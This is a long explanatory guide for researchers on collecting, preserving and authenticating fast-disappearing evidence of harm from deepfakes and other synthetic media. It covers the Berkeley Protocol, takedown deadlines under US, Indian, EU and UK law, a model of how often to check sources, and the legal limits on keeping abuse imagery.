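# Capturing, preserving and authenticating short-lived evidence of harm done with AI

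## What has to be shown, and why ordinary records fall short

Synthetic content is any image, video, audio recording or text generated or materially altered with artificial intelligence. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a convincing likeness of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a slightly wider definition from a 2023 White House order, which covers information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". This includes some content edited without AI.

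Much synthetic content is harmless, but some is used for fraud, sexual abuse, impersonation or election interference. Such content often does its harm and disappears within hours, because the poster deletes it, the platform removes it or it expires automatically. Anyone who later wants to establish what happened depends on what somebody saved at the time.

Incident databases are public catalogues of harmful events involving AI. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, covered more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) examined its editors' practice. By May 2026 it held 6,173 source reports, a figure McGregor (2026) used in the title of a talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Open-source investigation is fact-finding from information that anyone can lawfully see, buy or request, most of it online. Human rights investigators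 have done much to develop it into a method, and researchers who study AI misuse can borrow a good deal from them.

Metadata are data about a file or post, such as its creation time, its size and the account that uploaded it. A hash value is a short string of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the string, so matching hashes from January and June show that the two versions are identical. Chain of custody is the dated record of everyone who held or handled an item and what they did to it.

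### Five claims

Behind a sentence like "an AI-made video of this person did harm" stand five claims, and someone documenting the video may have to support each of them:

1. Existence: the content was online, and people saw it.
2. Fidelity: the saved copy matches what was online.
3. AI origin: AI made or altered the content.
4. Attribution: a particular person or tool was behind it.
5. Harm: the content hurt someone or something.

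Evidence for one of these points often doesn't help establish another. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) distinguishes whether a post existed, at the time and under the name shown in a screenshot, from whether its content was true. It describes a screenshot of a tweet under the name of Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, in which she appeared to write that she would not regret a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. She suffered serious online harassment, but the screenshot was fabricated. A researcher who had carefully saved and hashed it would have had an exact copy of the screenshot but no proof that the tweet had existed.

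People mistake AI-generated media for real media, and real media for AI-generated. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test of detection software, draws on the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which includes both actual deepfakes and false allegations of them. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), journalists and ordinary users, not automated detectors, identified the overwhelming majority of the fake political videos that fact-checkers documented in the 2024 elections. Such judgements may well be right, but a later reader needs the video to repeat them.

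Attribution covers more than one party. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes separate fields for the developer, who built the AI system, and the deployer, who used it. The person who posted a video may have been neither the developer nor the deployer.

People who track AI harm disagree about what to count. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that distinguishes an incident, where harm has occurred, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both. Atherton and McGregor include harm that nearly occurred, but only if something outside the system prevented it.

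It is much easier to show that a fake political video caused a narrow harm, such as forcing a candidate to deny having withdrawn, than to show that it changed an election result. *The Deepfakes We Missed* reports no documented case from the 2024 election cycle in which a forensic review after the vote found that a synthetic video had changed the result. Its nearest possible counterexample is an audio recording released in Slovakia in September 2023, during the pre-election media silence.

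### What the usual records keep

An Irish case shows how quickly even basic facts become unclear. On 22 October 2025, two days before Ireland's presidential election, Meta removed a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI. The account had posted a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, in which a synthetic newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video was online for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

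Engadget's *Meta removes AI deepfake video of Irish presidential candidate* cites The Irish Times and gives the number of shares as nearly 30,000. This turned views into shares and made the number of shares about 150 times larger. The Irish Post reported that the video was online for over 12 hours and gave a figure of nearly 200,000 views, apparently for several of the account's videos together. Some of these figures may be compatible, since some may cover one video and others the whole account. But Meta had removed the account, so readers could no longer check the counter on the page.

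The OECD monitor's entry for the event is *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025). Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, mentions "significant viewership" but gives no number. This is fairly typical of incident records, which are short accounts based on other people's reports. The AI Incident Database also relies on reports, but it has human editors and stricter rules. Atherton and McGregor state that it records public allegations of harm and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. They ask editors to keep the full text of each source and to avoid screenshots whose provenance can't be recovered when something better is available.

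This arrangement is sensible for counting and comparing incidents, but it makes all five claims rest on what a reporter happened to see and write down. If the reporter never had the file, an editor who keeps the article still has nothing that a forensic analyst could examine.

### A true event, or a true copy of a fake

War-crimes investigators have faced disappearing online evidence for longer than misuse researchers have. They often start work long after the events and cannot reach the scene, so videos that witnesses posted online may be the best material they have. According to Mehandru and Koenig's *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, one group, the Syrian Archive, had gathered more than 1.4 million videos of the conflict in Syria by 2019.

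The main guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published jointly by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school. It goes back to 2009, when the Center brought lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists together in Berkeley to discuss how digital tools could document abuses. Workshops and more than 150 consultations with experts followed. The two institutions released an advance version in 2020 and the final edition, available in the UN's six official languages, in 2022. They modeled it on two older UN protocols, one on investigating suspicious deaths and the other on documenting torture. The guide recommends no particular software because tools change faster than principles.

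The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases:

1. Online inquiry: searching for material and monitoring known sources.
2. Preliminary assessment: deciding whether an item is worth collecting, and whether it is safe to collect.
3. Collection: capturing the item, with a list of what to take alongside it.
4. Preservation: storing the item so that it stays unaltered and retrievable.
5. Verification: checking the source, the file and the content against one another.
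6. Investigative analysis: interpreting the material, drawing conclusions and finding the gaps.

Investigators go round this cycle many times, since a new finding usually sends them back to searching.

A misuse researcher can follow all six phases and still be trying to prove something quite different from an investigator who has a video of a hospital under shelling. That investigator wants to show that the shelling happened in that place on that day, and the file matters because of the event it records. Mehandru and Koenig list several dangers to the link between file and event: a real video with the wrong date or location, a staged scene, and an edited image. A court may also dismiss real footage as fake. Writing in Just Security, researchers from the human rights organisation WITNESS and a project called TRUE suggest that this is probably a bigger threat to trials than fake footage being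 admitted.

They also report that lawyers have raised the objection less often than one might expect, and give an example where it failed. Russia argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a photograph placing one of its soldiers near artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014 might be a montage. The court said in 2022 that pointing to "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the picture.

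The misuse researcher, by contrast, readily says that the events in the deepfake never happened, and has to prove that the file is a true copy of the fake as it circulated and that nobody has changed it since. A sceptic may answer that the researcher made or altered the video, or that it is a genuine recording which the person in it now wishes to disown. A shadow falling the wrong way may discredit a war-crimes exhibit, but it helps the misuse researcher show that the video is fake, provided the flaw was in the original and was not introduced when someone copied or compressed the file.

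The word "authentic" causes confusion here because archivists and lawyers use it differently, as the Protocol notes in a footnote. Its chapter on preservation uses the archivists' sense, in which an item is authentic if one can demonstrate that it has not changed since its collection. An unaltered copy of a deepfake is authentic in this sense, even though the scene it shows is false.

The older practice therefore helps most with fidelity, because hashing, storing the untouched original separately and keeping a chain of custody work the same way whether the content is true or false. It helps nearly as much with existence, because a good capture ties a file to an address, an account and a time. It helps only partly with attribution. War-crimes investigators know how to trace a video back through accounts and reposts, but they had no reason to ask which AI model had made it. Even when they trace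 a video, the Protocol advises them to speak only of the "first copy found online", since an earlier one may have passed through private messages or disappeared.

The borrowed methods are mostly of little help in showing that AI made a piece of content. Rewald, Simon and colleagues point out in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* that the Protocol's method of verification assumes a human source whose credibility can be assessed, and a verifiable link between the file and a physical event. A generated video may have neither. Its landmarks and shadows can be consistent with each other even if the scene never took place. Rewald and colleagues think the Protocol's insistence on corroboration, scepticism and careful custody holds up well, but for AI-affected evidence they also want a "chain of generation" that records such things as the model and the prompts. An outsider who finds a deepfake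 on a social network will rarely have any of that information. Checking a scene against the world can still show that it is false, but not that AI made it, because an actor or an ordinary video editor can also produce a false scene.

Carefully preserving a deepfake also does little to prove harm. A video of shelling often shows the harm itself, but a deepfake's harm lies mostly in what viewers believed and did afterwards, or in what happened to the person it imitated, and the file doesn't record these effects.

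### An invented case

The following example is made up, and later sections return to it. The day before a local vote, an account posts a 40-second fake video of a local official. It posts the video as a story, which would disappear after 24 hours, but someone deletes it after nine. Reporters hear about the video later and never see it. They have only a screenshot of one frame with the account's name above it.

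The screenshot is some evidence that the post existed. If it is genuine, the post was up and at least the person who took the screenshot saw it, but how many others did is unknown. It may not be genuine, because free tools produce convincing pictures of posts that nobody wrote. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) describes looking for the original through a search engine, fact-checking sites and web archives. A story that lasted nine hours inside an app could easily have escaped all three, so a failed search would prove little. A second screenshot from an unconnected viewer would be stronger evidence.

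The reporters have almost no evidence of fidelity. The video ran to 1,000 frames at 25 frames a second, and they have a picture of one frame, without sound. They can hash the screenshot and protect it from now on, but that doesn't preserve the rest of the video. The screenshot's history before it reached them is also unclear. Zaki and colleagues observe that a screenshot moves custody of a post from its author to a reader, and this reader probably kept no notes. Under the Protocol, a screenshot may be enough for an investigator's internal working papers, but investigators should use a sounder method to capture content that may serve as evidence.

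The screenshot is weak evidence that the video was made with AI. An analyst cannot study lip movements or a voice in a still image, and the screenshot file has its own metadata instead of the video's. The official's denial, if believable, is evidence that the speech never took place, but it does not show whether the maker used AI or hired an impersonator.

The reporters' evidence for attribution is an account name. They should record this lead exactly, but anyone can choose a name. The account called RTÉ News AI, for example, had no connection to RTÉ, and neither did its imitation newsreader. The image doesn't show who owns the account or which tool was used.

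The screenshot does not establish harm. The date of the post suggests a motive, but a reader who already suspects interference may mistake the date for proof of an effect. Evidence of an effect would have to come from elsewhere, such as a formal complaint by the official or accounts from voters of what they saw and what they did because of it.

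## How fast content disappears, and what to save first

Anyone who saw the fake video of the local official had at most nine hours to save it. The time a researcher has to save content depends largely on why it disappears.

Users can delete a post without notice, whether five minutes or five years after uploading it. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, notes that users also edit what they have uploaded. After an edit, the link still works, but the page no longer shows what people originally saw.

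Expiring formats are more predictable. A researcher who hears about a 24-hour story 20 hours after it went up has four hours left to save it, or less if the poster deletes it early.

A live stream or phone call may never be saved as a file. Some platforms keep recordings of streams for a limited time. Meta, for example, announced in February 2025 that Facebook would delete recordings of live videos after 30 days. But if a fraudster phones someone in the cloned voice of a relative and nobody records the call, the audio is lost when the call ends, leaving only the call log and the victim's memory.

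How quickly a platform will remove content is hard to predict. Meta took almost 12 hours to remove the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks. The type of report seems to have made the difference. A US law has since set a deadline for removing such images, so X may well act faster today.

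### Seized sites

When police seize a website, everything on it usually becomes unavailable to the public at once. In June 2026 US authorities seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published sexual deepfakes of famous women. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and both addresses now lead to law-enforcement notices.

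Outsiders already have difficulty establishing how much material the sites held. The Justice Department described thousands of forgeries, while the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey described hundreds of thousands of images and videos. French investigators, whose colleagues arrested an alleged administrator in Nice, counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people. All three descriptions may fit the same collection, but nobody can now check them by visiting the sites.

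In September the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 more sites, which showed about 1,200 people. The office believed this was the largest seizure of such sites in history (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). The office was presumably comparing the number of sites seized, since the French figure for people depicted is more than ten times as high.

Outsiders get no warning of a seizure, and they lose the comments, usernames and upload dates along with the images. The police may hold a copy, but researchers can't count on seeing it. Some text may survive in court papers. The affidavit in the June case, for example, describes CFake's landing page and terms and conditions. Publicity can have the same effect as a seizure. Cole notes that MrDeepfakes.com, a very large site of this kind, shut down in May 2025 after an investigation by the Canadian Broadcasting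 Corporation, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat. Anyone investigating a similar site would be wise to finish collecting before publishing.

### Deadlines set by law

The main US deadline for removing content comes from the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It covers intimate images published without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

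The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the potential penalty at $53,088 per violation.

The 48 hours start when someone requests removal, so an image could be online for a year before its subject finds it and then disappear the same afternoon. The Act also protects platforms from liability if they remove something in good faith that turns out to be lawful, so they have little reason to hesitate. But the Act doesn't apply to a non-sexual political fake like the video of the official.

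The Act doesn't require the platform to keep a copy of what it removes. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC suggests hashing removed images to stop them from reappearing, but nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash. The FTC also wants platforms to give each removal request a number, so that the person who made it, the platform and the police know they are discussing the same image. A researcher helping a victim should write this number down.

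India's deadlines are much shorter. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content once they have "actual knowledge" of it, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026). The three hours start when the government flags the content or a court orders its removal, according to News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026). For complaints in sensitive cases, such as nudity or impersonation, the limit has fallen from 24 hours to two. A minister gave that figure to parliament in August, as reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026).

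Unlike the US Act, India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (text on Indian Kanoon) require platforms to keep what they remove. Platforms must preserve the content and associated records for 180 days for investigation purposes, "without vitiating the evidence in any manner", and for longer if a court or an authorised agency requires it. In March 2026 the government proposed to clarify that 180 days is a minimum. The law firm JSA warns in *Evolving safe harbour framework for intermediaries* (2026) of a conflict with India's data protection law, which requires companies to delete personal data once it has served its purpose.

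The Indian duty applies when a platform removes something because of an order or a complaint, or voluntarily because the content broke the rules. It doesn't mention deletion by the poster. If the official's video had been posted in India and the platform had removed it after a complaint, police could probably still have obtained it five months later, but this rule would not have helped them if the poster had deleted it first. The rule also gives researchers and journalists no right to see the copy.

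The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online sets an even shorter deadline. Hosting services must comply with a removal order within one hour, and they must keep what they remove for six months. The US Act could therefore have required platforms to keep copies without giving them more time to remove content.

Britain has set the same time limit as the United States for removing intimate images. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says platforms must take them down within 48 hours of a report. *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that search services have the same obligation. An image may therefore disappear from search results while a copy remains online, and a researcher who relies on a search engine may wrongly conclude that it is gone.

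Some of these laws also cover copies of removed content. Large platforms in India must now use automated tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official orders. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders.

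The youth wing of the opposition Congress party argues that the system catches much more than that. Its social media head has petitioned the Delhi High Court over posts that Meta blocked, including birthday greetings and wedding invitations. According to the petition, the posts had only one thing in common, which was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

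A researcher who misses the first copy of a file can't rely on finding an exact duplicate later. A cropped or compressed version may escape a filter for identical files, but it is worse evidence of what the original looked like. Asking a colleague abroad may also help. Meta made the posts in the petition "unavailable in India", but they may have remained available elsewhere.

### What studies have measured

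Two of the best-known figures come from human rights groups that rechecked material they had already found. In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social media content it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619 of 5,396 items, about 11%, were gone. The same report cites a Syrian Archive estimate that about 21% of the roughly 1.75 million YouTube videos the archive had preserved were no longer available on YouTube by June 2020.

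These losses are serious because any of the missing videos might have been evidence of a crime. But the losses built up over years, and both groups could count only items that lasted long enough for someone to find them, so neither total includes a video that disappeared after three hours without anyone saving it.

The Pew Research Center largely avoided this problem in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). It collected a sample of tweets as people posted them in spring 2023, then checked until mid-June whether they were still public. About 1% had disappeared within an hour, 3% within a day, 10% within a week, 15% within a month and 18% by the end. Usually the whole account had become unavailable, not just the tweet.

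Pew's sample consisted mostly of ordinary tweets. Harmful synthetic content probably disappears faster on average, because people complain about it and some posters want to hide what they did. But X left 25 of the nude images in the 2024 experiment online for weeks. None of these studies gives a typical lifetime for deepfakes, so the lifetimes in the calculations below are assumptions.

### Deciding what to save

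The Protocol's preliminary assessment is meant to keep investigators from collecting too much or violating people's privacy. It has five tests: relevance, reliability, likelihood of removal, safety, and the duties that come with holding the item.

An item is relevant if the investigator can explain why it might matter to the case. Under the Protocol, investigators should record the reason, which can be as simple as a tag with a date, place or incident. The Protocol allows for investigators collecting too much at the start, when it is hard to know what will be important.

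The reliability test is a first check of the file's metadata, any linked information and the source, including an attempt to find the original upload. It needs some adapting for synthetic content. The video of the official is no evidence of what the official said, but it is still worth collecting, and the researcher needs to know whether it is the upload voters saw or a copy somebody edited afterwards.

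The Protocol suggests judging how likely content is to be removed by considering who the source seems to be, where the content is, and whether it breaks the service's terms. Graphic or offensive content is among the most likely to be removed, even though it may be the best evidence. A mainstream platform may remove a sexual deepfake within two days of a complaint, while a site that exists to publish such material will probably leave it up until someone closes the site.

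When content is likely to be removed, the Protocol's rule is to collect the most reliable known version at once and keep looking for earlier or better ones. Suppose that seven hours after the official's video went up, a researcher has found only a blurry repost. She should save the repost and then look for the story. If she spends three hours looking for the story first, it will be gone, and the repost may be too.

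This rule lets her save something before she has finished checking its reliability, but it doesn't let her skip the last two tests. The safety test mainly concerns files that could damage the investigator's system. The subsequent duties test includes storing the item securely and complying with data protection law. Even in urgent cases, copying some content may itself be a crime. The British government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new offence of "screenshotting" an intimate image without consent.

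If several items pass the tests, it makes sense to start with the one likely to disappear soonest. This is usually a live stream, followed by a story or a post that people are already reporting, then other posts from accounts the platform may suspend. News articles about the incident can normally wait until the next day.

Researchers can also cause the loss themselves. Reporting a video to the platform, or asking the poster for comment, may lead to its removal within minutes. If copying the video is lawful, it is better to copy it first. But this justifies a delay of only minutes, because the video may be hurting someone in the meantime.

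### How often to check

One way to find short-lived content is to monitor, or repeatedly check, the same accounts, sites or search terms. Under the Protocol, investigators should keep a list of what they monitor, why, who does it and how often.

A simple model shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose that every item has the same chance of disappearing in the next hour, however long it has already been online. Lifetimes are then exponential, with some rate r per hour, and the share of items still online after u hours is e^(−ru). If a researcher checks every T hours and items appear at random times, the wait between posting and the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T hours. Averaging e^(−ru) over those waits gives:

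share caught = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If the half-life is six hours, half of all items are gone six hours after posting, and the rate r is 0.693 divided by 6, or about 0.116 per hour. With daily checks, rT is about 2.77, and the share caught is 0.9375 divided by 2.77, or 34%. The table adds a shorter and a longer half-life.

| Frequency of checks | Two-hour half-life | Six-hour half-life | 48-hour half-life |
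|---|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 12% | 34% | 85% |
| Every 6 hours | 42% | 72% | 96% |
| Every hour | 85% | 94% | 99% |

For items with a six-hour half-life, going from one check a day to four raises the share caught by 38 percentage points. Going from four to 24 raises it by only 22 more. Catching 90% would require checking a little more often than every two hours. Going from one check a day to four also helps more on accounts whose posts disappear quickly, adding 30 points at a two-hour half-life and 11 at a 48-hour one.

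The timing of checks can matter as much as their frequency. If an account always posts at six in the evening, a daily check at nine the next morning comes 15 hours later and catches about 18% of items with a six-hour half-life. A daily check at midnight would catch half of them with the same amount of work.

The model optimistically assumes that the account is already on the list, that the researcher sees everything on it, and that saving an item takes no time. In the invented case, the account might have been unknown until it posted the video.

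The assumption that content disappears at a constant rate is also wrong for social media as a whole. If tweets had kept disappearing at the 3% daily rate Pew found at first, about 60% would have gone within a month, but Pew found that only 15% had. Some posts probably disappear quickly while most stay up for a long time. A researcher can approximate this by treating the content as a mixture of groups with different half-lives.

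That mixture biases what gets saved. If people posted 1,000 fake videos, half with a two-hour half-life and half with a 48-hour one, daily checks would catch about 60 of the first group and 423 of the second. The short-lived videos would make up 12% of the collection rather than half. Hourly checks would catch about 423 and 496, raising the short-lived videos' share to 46%.

The bias doesn't depend on the exponential model. If posting times are random relative to the checks, the chance that an item lasting less than one interval is still up at a check is its lifetime divided by the interval. An item that lasts more than a day is certain to be up for a daily check. The official's video was up for nine hours, so daily checks would have had a 9 in 24 chance (37.5%) of finding it. Checks every six hours would have been certain to find it, provided the account was on the list.

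Even if every item has a six-hour half-life, the items that daily checks catch last almost 16 hours on average, compared with under nine for the whole set. A researcher who calculated the average lifetime from the saved items alone would get nearly twice the true figure.

How long content stays up is probably related to other things that researchers care about. Videos that shock people may attract complaints and disappear quickly, and careful posters may delete theirs quickly too. A collection built from daily checks would then contain too many fakes that moderators tolerated or never noticed, and too few from people who knew how to hide. If the researcher checks some accounts hourly and others daily, the accounts checked hourly will look more active, relative to the others, than they really were. This is a good reason to log the time of every check, including those that found nothing.

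## Material that is unlawful or harmful to keep

A researcher who checks suspicious accounts every hour may eventually open an image that is a crime to save. Software that saves everything automatically may put such an image on the team's server before anyone has looked at it. Before monitoring begins, the team should decide what it will never save and whom to tell when such material turns up. The law differs between countries, and the Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, recommends getting advice from lawyers who know the jurisdictions involved.

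### Child sexual abuse material

In Britain it is illegal to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, and the government's factsheet on this part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this includes AI-generated images. Someone charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In Atkins v DPP (2000) the High Court accepted that genuine research might be one, but said courts could treat such claims with scepticism. The defence does little to help someone who collects images online, because downloading an image counts as making it, which the defence doesn't cover.

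The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession of abuse material, including realistic images as well as photographs of real children. Member states may allow defences for purposes such as scientific work, so whether a researcher has a defence depends on national law.

US federal law has no general exception that lets researchers or journalists keep child sexual abuse material. It does give a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This protects people who find an image by accident, but not people building a collection.

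In August 2026, a US federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his home, a ruling that may seem to give American researchers more freedom. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges expressed "some concerns" about the Supreme Court decisions that led to this result but considered themselves bound by them.

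A researcher would be unwise to rely on this ruling. The government conceded that the images did not depict any real child, which someone who finds a file online can rarely know. The British factsheet says offenders often use the likenesses of real children, and mentions a webpage with links to AI models featuring 128 named victims. The ruling also concerns possession in a private home, not on an office server. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images, so sending a file to a colleague could be a crime even where keeping it is not. The Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* describes another case, in which a court rejected a similar constitutional challenge and a jury convicted an Ohio man of receiving and possessing AI-generated images.

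Britain is planning an exception for people who test AI systems. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce such material, or took a significant legal risk if they did. The Act lets the government authorise testers, who would include technology firms and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until the government makes regulations under it. The defence would not cover saving images that other people have posted, because it would apply only to testing technology.

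The Act also makes it an offence to possess an AI model adapted to make sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August. The Act provides defences for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, but none for research as such. A researcher who downloaded a model to show how offenders had made an image would have to prove that they did so to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

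### Intimate images of adults

Laws on sexual deepfakes of adults mostly target people who make or publish them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication rather than possession. A 2024 EU directive also targets people who make such images public, and member states have until June 2027 to write it into national law.

According to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a British Act of 2025 made it a crime to create an explicit deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to. A researcher who runs a victim's photograph through a "nudify" app to show that the app could have produced the fake may therefore commit the same offence as the person who made the fake.

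According to Kingsley Napley, the new British offence of copying an intimate image applies only when the sender has shared the image so that it can be viewed for a limited time. It therefore does not cover every screenshot of an intimate image. In August the part of the Act containing this offence was in force only for some purposes.

### Privacy, copyright and platform terms

A deepfake of a real person is personal data even though it is false. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar British law, anyone who stores it needs a specific and legitimate purpose. Data about someone's sex life or political opinions get extra protection. The exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves is unlikely to cover a deepfake someone else posted. Research and journalism have their own exemptions, which vary by country. The United States relies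 mostly on state laws and on federal laws for particular sectors.

The Protocol adapts the GDPR's principle of data minimisation for investigators. They should collect an item only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and are collecting no more than the purpose justifies. The guide generally recommends choosing items by hand over automated bulk collection, which can leave investigators unaware of what they hold. In the invented case of the fake video of a local official, the principle would justify saving the video, the account page and comments from people who believed it, but probably not the profiles of everyone who watched it.

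Copyright is usually a bigger problem when publishing a file than when storing it. The Protocol warns that permission has to come from the material's creator, who may not be the person who uploaded it. The anonymous maker of a deepfake is unlikely to sue, but a broadcaster whose footage appears in it might. Exceptions such as fair use are often narrow. It helps to credit the creator and show only a short extract.

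Many platforms forbid accounts under false names and scraping (collecting pages automatically). Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, and the usual penalty is losing the account. Whether it is also illegal depends on the country. A US appeals court decided in 2022 that scraping LinkedIn's public pages probably didn't violate the federal hacking law, but the scraping company later lost on breach of contract. EU law lets some researchers request data from large platforms instead.

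The Protocol accepts that investigators may need false identities for their own safety when searching and monitoring. It does not allow them to use a false identity to get into a restricted group or coax information out of someone, or to use a leaked password.

### Records without the file

When researchers can't keep a file, they can still leave a record that others can partly check. They should first report child abuse material to an authorised hotline. In Britain this is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes as one of the few organisations licensed to search for such material. In the United States it is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The researcher should send the address of the page, not a copy of the image, and log the time and any reference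 number. Police can use the number to find the report later, and the hotline may be willing to confirm that the report exists. Other readers can't check what the image showed or whether AI made it.

Sometimes a report leads to a much fuller public record. The Anderegg case began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram message to the CyberTipline and noted that an image in it appeared to be computer-generated. In the same conversation, the sender said he had made the images by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The court opinion describes these details, so the public can read the evidence that the images were AI-generated and who made them without seeing the images themselves, although no jury has yet assessed that evidence.

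Incident databases can link to such rulings. OECD's *US Court Rules Private Possession of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Protected* (2026) describes the case using only text, and the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) gives the case number, which readers can use to find the judgment. But most reports to hotlines never lead to a published judgment.

The simplest record is the address, the account name, the time and a short description. A later reader can compare the address and time with the platform's records or other people's reports, but has to take the description on trust. If it is lawful to view the image, two colleagues can make the description more credible by each writing one before they compare notes. Nobody should look at child abuse material again to improve a description. The address should stay out of public records, since it could lead people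 to the image.

An authorised body that holds the file can compute its hash to compare with any copy that turns up later, and can also look for a match among known files. The British police database of child abuse images contains millions of files, and border officers can scan a phone for matches in about 15 seconds. According to the factsheet, the officer receives an alert but doesn't see the image.

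A match shows that the police already had the file. The lack of a match shows very little, because the scan can't recognise new images, including freshly generated ones. Neither result shows whether AI made the image.

Having a custodian keep the file itself preserves the most evidence. For an adult image, the custodian could be the victim's lawyer or an archive with restricted access. Readers with permission can examine the whole file, while others have to rely on the custodian's account. The researcher and the custodian should agree in writing who may see the file and what happens to it if the custodian stops operating. For child abuse material, the custodian has to be the police or another body with legal authority, and a researcher must not download the file in order to deliver it.

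Authorised bodies can also publish totals that nobody else could lawfully compile. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 in 2024.

### The person in the image

Keeping a file, showing it to an analyst and publishing part of it are separate decisions. A victim may agree to one and refuse the others, so it is best to ask about each. Neither a child's consent nor a parent's makes it lawful to keep child abuse material.

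The Protocol advises against unnecessarily showing the full extent of suffering or violence. A public version of an adult image should hide the face and body, preferably with solid blocks, since software can sometimes partly reverse a light blur. It is often better to publish no image. Only named people should be able to open the untouched file. This approach doesn't work for child abuse material, because nobody can make a blurred version without holding the original.

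Researchers should be careful about promising victims secrecy. If a case reaches a criminal court, prosecutors may have to give the defence everything an investigation collected. A judge may agree to withhold a victim's identity, but there is no guarantee.

Victims may want every copy destroyed, including one that could help convict the person who made it. The same file might also help clear an innocent suspect. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims and some research.

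Britain has found a partial solution to this conflict. Under a section of the Act that was not yet in force in August, courts will be able to order people convicted of intimate image offences to destroy the images. They won't be able to require irreversible deletion until the time for an appeal has run out and any appeal is over. A researcher could do much the same by locking the file as soon as the victim asks and deleting it when the case ends. If no case is under way or planned, the researcher should normally do as the victim wishes, and can keep a written description if the victim agrees.

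If someone in Britain reports an image, platforms may remove cropped versions too, because they must take down copies that are "substantially the same". An adult victim considering legal action may want to save a copy before reporting the image.

### Deletion and the protection of staff

Some laws set a minimum time for keeping data and others set a maximum. The Protocol therefore asks organisations to write retention and deletion policies before they start collecting, along with rules on who may see and share each type of data. They should log what was deleted, by whom, when and why. If there is no log, a defence lawyer could suggest that the missing files would have helped the accused. Staff also need to delete working copies and backups, or the victim's image may still be on the server.

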